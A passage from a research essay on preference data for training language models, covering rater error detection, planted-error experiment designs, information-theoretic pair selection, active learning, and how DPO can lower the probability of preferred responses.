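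Omissions were also the most common error in model-written reasoning with no planted errors. GPT-5.2 judged that between 56% and 68% of the explanations sampled from six models had an omission. It was one of the six models, but its verdicts agreed with human checks 92% of the time. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because writers often leave out steps that readers can fill in.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording. When the language was hedged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4% of workers reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it was confident, with words such as "clearly" and "without doubt". Their trust in the model hardly changed. The experiment did not test pairs, but a rater comparing two responses might likewise look less closely at the more confident one. Near-copies tend to have the same tone, which would remove this bias.

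These rates may be higher than in ordinary preference labelling, because the researchers asked workers directly whether there was an error. A worker could also have answered yes because of something other than the planted error.

### Finding the faulty step

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because researchers can ask which step is wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students ten solutions each to school-level word problems. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine had a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a wrong operator (the error in the faulty train answer). Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

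Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly. Since nine out of ten solutions were wrong, someone who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. The share of faulty steps that students located is more informative, because it is harder to guess. With plain text it was 66.1%, so students missed about a third of the errors in school problems, even though they had taken university-level courses, knew they were looking for errors and had no time limit.

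Other students saw the same reasoning in one of three interactive displays. Students did best with a diagram whose lines connected each quantity to the results that depended on it. Those who used it located 85.2% of the faulty steps and took slightly less time on average than those who read plain text. This suggests raters can find more errors when they can see how the steps depend on one another, even without a second response to compare. But the diagram also had a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps, and any of these could have helped.

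If the connecting lines were responsible, the diagram should have helped most with relational errors. Zhou and colleagues compared the four displays on each of the nine kinds of error and found no significant differences. But only about 31 students used each display, and each student saw one example of each kind of error, so these comparisons could have detected only a very large difference.

Longer reasoning makes these connections harder to follow. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Four of them had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. The paper also gives an example that reverses the train problem, in which a model says the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 (it was 1990) and then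 subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the date, so the error is in the date itself and not in the connection between the steps. A rater who only checks whether each step follows from the last will miss it.

Even careful readers may misjudge how the steps in a model's reasoning affect one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that the actual effects differ substantially from what people expect. A rater can still judge whether the written argument is valid, but can't safely assume that a faulty step caused the wrong answer.

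### An experiment with planted errors

None of these studies varied both the similarity of a pair and the type of error, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The translation studies used pairs without an answer key, and the reasoning studies planted errors in unpaired responses. An experiment that planted different types of error in paired responses would show which ones comparison helps raters find.

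Researchers could start with correct solutions to a range of problems and plant one error in each. The other response in the pair would either be correct or contain the same error. For the train question, a rater who compares the faulty answer with a near-copy would have these clues:

| Planted error | Other response is correct | Other response has the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Local: misreads the arrival time as 16:54 | 16:54 in one and 16:45 in the other | Only the question gives the right time |
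| Relational: adds the stop | Plus in one and minus in the other | No contrast between the responses |
| Omission: ignores the stop | A subtraction with no counterpart | Neither response subtracts the stop |

Each faulty response would appear in four displays: alone, with a near-copy, with a reworded response that takes the same steps, and with a response that uses a different method. When both responses share the error, the one using a different method would have to make the same mistake, for example by counting from hour to hour and then adding the stop. The faulty response would be identical in every display, so only the response beside it could make its error easier to find.

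Half of the responses should contain no error, so that raters can't do well by rejecting everything. Raters would mark where a response goes wrong and explain the problem in a sentence. A mark would count only if the explanation matched the planted error. For an omission, raters would mark where the missing step should go. They would then give a preference label, which would show how often raters choose correctly without finding the error.

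Each rater would see a question only once. Because a second look helps by itself, one group should read a single response twice, in about the time other raters spend on a pair. If this group found as many errors as the raters who saw two responses, the benefit of seeing pairs would come from rereading. Another group should give only preference labels and answer questions about errors at the end, since people may search harder when they expect those questions.

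Structure-mapping theory predicts that the near-copy and the reworded response will help most with the added stop. Its prediction for the omission is less clear, because the extra subtraction in the correct response is a useful clue but has no counterpart in the faulty one. If raters detected omissions much more often when comparing responses than when judging single ones, comparison would help with the error that Park and colleagues found to be the hardest to notice.

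When both responses share an error, raters might do no better with similar pairs than with single responses, and they might do worse if they take the matching answers as confirmation. The different method might help here, since it gives raters another way to see that the stop shouldn't be added.

If raters found 40% of omissions in single responses, researchers would need about 175 independent judgements per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the 5% significance level. If the benefit of a near-copy differed by 15 percentage points between two kinds of error, they would need about 350 judgements for each combination of error and display to detect that difference.

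## Are the pairs that are easiest to label the most useful for training?

A developer could make labels almost perfectly accurate by pairing every correct train answer with a paragraph of nonsense. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to reject nonsense, which it can probably do already, but would learn nothing about whether to add or subtract the stop. The pairs that raters label most accurately may therefore not be the most useful for training.

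### How much a label can teach

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a choice in bits. If a rater will prefer one response with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

On average, a label can't give a reward model more information than the model's uncertainty about that label beforehand. That uncertainty is 1 bit for an even choice, 0.97 bits for a 60/40 choice and 0.29 bits for a 95/5 choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewards differ by 0.4 for a 60/40 choice and by 2.9 for a 95/5 choice. So once a reward model can predict raters' choices on wide-gap pairs with 95% confidence, each further label on such a pair adds at most 0.29 bits on average.

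This seems to favour close pairs, but a label can be uncertain for two reasons. The reward model may not have learned which response people prefer, or people may be divided or prone to mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one response, the next person's label is almost unpredictable no matter how much the model has learned.

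Active learning chooses the next examples to label by what the model would learn from them, so it has to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a standard rule, which picks the pair whose label has the most mutual information with the reward model's parameters. This mutual information is the uncertainty of the model's overall prediction minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right parameters were known. The table applies the rule to three cases.

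| Reward model | How often the rater picks the better response | Uncertainty before the label | Uncertainty due to the rater | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell which is better | 95% | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Can't tell which is better | 60% | 1.00 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Already knows | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

The reward model's prediction is equally uncertain in the first two cases, but the more accurate rater's label provides about 25 times as much information. The best pair to label is therefore one that is easy for the rater but hard for the reward model. The faulty train answer and its near-copy could be such a pair, if raters notice the sign and the reward model hasn't learned what the sign means.

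Developers can't observe the two kinds of uncertainty directly, so they often train several reward models and look for pairs on which the models disagree. If every model predicts a 60/40 split, the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the raters. But the models could also agree because they share a mistake, and developers would then miss the pairs that could correct it.

### Wide gaps or uncertain outcomes

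*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes two common rules for choosing pairs. Uncertainty sampling chooses the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. Maximum difference sampling chooses the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, assuming that their labels are more reliable. The survey favours a third approach based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely the reward model's parameters can be estimated from a label.

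A simple case shows why neither extreme is best. Suppose two responses differ by an amount d on one feature, such as the number of correct steps, and the reward model has to learn that feature's weight w. The Fisher information in one label is

I(w) = d² p(1 − p), where p = σ(wd).

p(1 − p) is largest when the choice is even, but d² is largest when the responses differ most. If w is 1, a 60/40 pair provides 0.04 units of information and a 99/1 pair provides 0.21. The maximum is 0.44, at about 92/8, so a fairly easy pair can be about eleven times as useful as a 60/40 pair for learning how much one feature matters.

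Near-ties can be more useful when responses differ on several features. If one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, the label shows how raters trade accuracy against clarity. But Shubatt and Yang's participants made the most mistakes when the options' advantages offset each other.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection rules, using a large language model instead of people to label the pairs. For each prompt, 30 models wrote responses, and a group of small neural networks estimated each response's reward r and the uncertainty s of that estimate. One rule picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Another, DeltaUCB, picked the pair with the highest value of

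(r₁ − r₂) + β(s₁ + s₂),

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. With β at 1, a pair with a predicted gap of 2 and uncertainties of 0.2 scores 2.4. A pair with a predicted gap of 1 and uncertainties of 1 scores 3, because its true gap could be wider.

DeltaUCB and a related rule that favours pairs with wide quality gaps produced better reward models and better fine-tuned models than the established rules. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. These results support choosing pairs with wide gaps, although both rules also favour pairs whose quality is uncertain. The ranking of the rules could change with human raters, whose mistakes on close pairs may differ from a language model's.

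### What does the label reward?

If the preferred response is longer, warmer and better reasoned than the other, the label doesn't show which difference mattered. A reward model could fit a thousand such labels by learning to favour length, and would then score a long wrong answer above a short right one. The faulty train answer and its near-copy match in length and tone, so a reward model can only fit their label by learning something about the sign or the total.

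Dissimilar pairs can also separate these causes if the better response is sometimes the shorter or colder one, but this takes more labels. A model can't learn how to weigh accuracy against clarity from near-copies if the two responses in a pair never differ in both.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo made small revisions to each answer to improve its correctness, clarity and engagement. The researchers counted every revision as the preferred response, without having a person or model check that it was better. They then trained Llama on these pairs and on three other sets made from the same prompts. The table gives the largest change in Llama's score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with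 known answers.

| How the researchers made each pair | Words in common | DPO, June version | Best method, June version | Best method, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a GPT-4-turbo revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two answers from Llama, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 | +5.05 |
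| Two answers from other models, with existing AI judgements | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 | +4.80 |

The comparison between revisions and new answers is the most informative, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both. On the June version, revisions did better with all four training methods that learn from the contrast between responses. New answers did better when Llama only learned to imitate the preferred response, so their quality was probably not the problem. From the contrast, Llama may have learned irrelevant differences between the new answers and the responses paired with them.

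Revisions had a less certain advantage over two answers from Llama. The lead shrank from 3 points on the June version to 0.6 on the August one, and DPO did worse with revisions on both. Each score is also the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself, which inflates the results for every method. The revisions were not near-copies. Turning one response into the other took an average of 1,108 character changes, compared with 1,258 for two answers from Llama.

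People can also make pairs by revising responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1, though apparently to widen the gap in quality rather than to keep the changes small. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats corrected machine translations as preferred to the originals. A person who corrects the plus sign in the train answer supplies a preference and also shows where the error is. Correcting a response takes more work than choosing between two, so a fair comparison of the two methods has to count the rater's time.

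Another option is to choose pairs that differ on a feature the system still needs to learn about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this for robots by showing a person two movements to compare. The paper's model of the person allows for features the person ignores, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every difference in reward affects the choice.

### Training on the correction alone

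Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* by telling the model which words to change. A script or a language model finds the first place where a response breaks an instruction about how to reason, such as which language to use. It replaces the words at fault, usually one or two tokens, and the model being trained continues from there. Training then rewards the model for producing the corrections, while a separate term keeps the rest of its output close to what it would have written before.

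The model, Qwen3-32B, originally followed 13% of the reasoning instructions in the ReasonIF benchmark. It followed 87% after training on the corrections alone, compared with 40% after training on the same responses in full. Since the text was identical, most of the improvement probably came from concentrating the training on the corrections. Training on the corrections alone also lowered the model's score on a test of competition mathematics from 61% to 57%.

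The corrections didn't come from people, and the instructions were about the form of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model would learn to correct a misplaced plus sign. The researchers also leave to future work a comparison with DPO, which would use the original and corrected words as a preference pair. But the result supports the attribution argument, because knowing where a response went wrong made the same text far more useful.

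### Keeping only the widest gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for easy pairs in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, using human labels from HH-RLHF. They point out that when people split 60/40 on a pair, training on a single label treats the chosen response as if everyone preferred it. Estimating the true split to within 10 percentage points would take dozens of labels. A single label misrepresents people much less when 95% of them agree.

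The researchers trained a reward model on all the pairs and used it to measure the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. They kept the pairs with the largest differences, trained a new reward model on these, and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred that language model's response to the one that human raters had preferred in the original data. For each kind of subset, the table gives the result for the size that worked best.

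| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest differences | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Discarding about half the human labels improved all three models. Choosing the best subset after seeing the results exaggerates the gains, but they are about 10 points, which is large for a test of 512 prompts. Filtering also raised the win rate with DPO from 66.8% to 73.6%. When the researchers kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

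The filtered reward models made more confident predictions, but their accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed. Lin and colleagues also found that performance tended to fall when they kept fewer than 50% to 60% of the pairs, and suspect that the remaining preferences were too simple. This is consistent with the Fisher calculation, in which wide differences help until the outcome is almost certain.

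The reward gap between two responses is distinct from their dissimilarity. *ZEBRA* (Jung, Park and Jung, 2025) separated the two by choosing pairs according to the models that wrote them. It paired responses either from the models with the best benchmark results or from models with similar patterns of results. It assumed that the stronger model's response was better, so neither people nor models labelled individual pairs. Average performance was 0.31 when pairs were chosen for quality and 0.29 when they were chosen for similarity, and neither differed significantly from training on AI labels. Models with 3 billion parameters did better with pairs chosen for quality, while models with 7 or 8 billion did better with pairs chosen for similarity. The best gap may therefore depend on what the model can already do, as expected if a label's value depends on what the model hasn't yet learned.

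### When training lowers the probability of the preferred response

DPO can do harm even when the label is right. Its loss depends on how much more probable the preferred response becomes relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less probable. Responses that nobody labelled then become more probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

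Researchers trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. In one model, OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The researchers had assigned the labels themselves, so rater error can't explain the result.

The cause is how a language model represents tokens. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and gives a token a higher score when these numbers match its internal state. DPO pushes that state towards the preferred token and away from the rejected one. When the two tokens are similar, the features they share cancel out, so DPO pushes the state in the direction of their differences.

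As a simplified example, suppose one number measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The push is the number for "No" minus the number for "Never", or −1. Each word's score changes by its number times the push, which is −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", in line with the label. But if the probabilities started at 65% for "No", 30% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they are now 19%, 3% and 78%.

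The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues had two models respond to unsafe requests, then used DPO to teach them to refuse. Other models labeled the pairs, with refusal ranked above compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training instead reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered the refusal rate.

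Similar wording was a poor predictor of the problem. Razin and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs separated by few edits were responsible. When they tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, the number of edits didn't predict which preferred responses would lose probability. Their own measure, the CHES score, did. If a is the sum of the model's internal states across the preferred response, and b is the same sum for the rejected one, then

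CHES = a · b − a · a.

A higher score predicts a larger loss. Two identical responses score 0, but a rejected response that is similar and longer can score above 0, which helps explain why counting edits fails. A developer therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the faulty train answer and its near-copy would cause problems, and would have to check the pair using the model being trained.

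How often each pair appears also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a theoretical case in which DPO makes a better response less probable and a worse one more probable, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In this case, comparing one particular pair much more often than the others fixes the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair, labelled by a language model, also changed the probability of responses with similar meanings. With many pairs, these changes can interfere with one another and may lower the probability of preferred responses.

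### Ways to prevent the loss

Developers can filter out pairs with high CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, training no longer reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. If people had labelled the data, the filter would have discarded at least 85% of their labels, so a developer would do better to calculate the scores before labelling. This is possible because swapping the labels only changes which response serves as *a*.

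Another fix is to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability. This also stopped the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also changed the loss. One of their methods, APO-zero, explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. With revised pairs, it produced the gain of 7.65 points, compared with only 0.55 for DPO. APO-zero suits data whose preferred responses are better than the model's usual output. If they are worse, raising their probability can harm the model, and a variant that lowers both probabilities did better.

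These results may also help explain why the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests learned least from the most similar pairs. The tests used DPO, so part of the disadvantage could come from the training method instead of the labels. A separate reward model avoids this particular failure because its scores aren't probabilities that have to add up to 1.

### Which pairs should people label?

Developers can have a language model label most pairs and people label the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on AI labels, then use its scores to check each label. They keep the label if the AI's preferred response scores much higher than the other response, and reverse it automatically if it scores much lower. People judge the pairs in between, starting with those closest to the cutoff for reversal. The reward model is then retrained on the corrected data, and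 the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF and a set of summaries, the method reached the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. However, it can miss mistakes that the AI makes consistently. If the AI always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and its scores will strongly match the wrong labels. People would see almost none of these pairs, because Xu and colleagues ask them to check less than 0.1% of the data from the region of strong agreement. A larger random check would help people find these mistakes.

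The method also sends people many pairs with small reward gaps, where human labels may be least reliable. A small gap can mean that the responses are equally good, or that the reward model has missed a decisive difference, such as a plus sign. Human labels are much more useful in the second case. Sorting by reward gap doesn't separate the two cases, but a measure of similarity might help find nearly identical responses that reach different final answers.

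Human labels can also guide the AI instead of replacing its labels one by one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives language models nearly the same instructions as its human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set. A single human label, whether correct or mistaken, can then influence many AI labels.

### An experiment with equal budgets

To find out which kinds of pairs are most useful for training, researchers would need to spend the same amount of human labelling time on each kind and compare the resulting models. Comparing equal numbers of labels would be unfair, because a rater might label 90 pairs of nearly identical answers in an hour but only 30 pairs of long, dissimilar ones.

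Separate groups of raters would work on the same problems, each of which has a known answer and verified steps. They would label pairs of near-copies, pairs of reworded answers with the same steps, or pairs of answers that use different methods. Each type would include pairs with wide and narrow quality gaps. Another group would label pairs chosen by active learning, and another would correct single responses instead.

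The researchers would train two models on each set of pairs, one with the raters' labels and one with labels from the answer key. If near-copies produced the best model with the answer key but not with the raters' labels, they would be useful pairs that are too hard for these raters to label accurately. If near-copies produced a bad model with both sets of labels, better raters wouldn't help. The researchers would also train a reward model, and use DPO with and without a term that protects the preferred response, to see whether the result depends on the method.

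The test would use new problems with verified reasoning errors. In half of them, the wrong solution would be longer and tidier than the right one, so that a model couldn't succeed by favouring length or layout. Researchers would measure whether the reward models score the right solution higher and whether the trained language models make fewer errors in their own reasoning. If each model had its own set of problems, they would need about 1,250 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the 5% significance level; they would probably need fewer if all the models answered the same ones. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same labels can produce different models.
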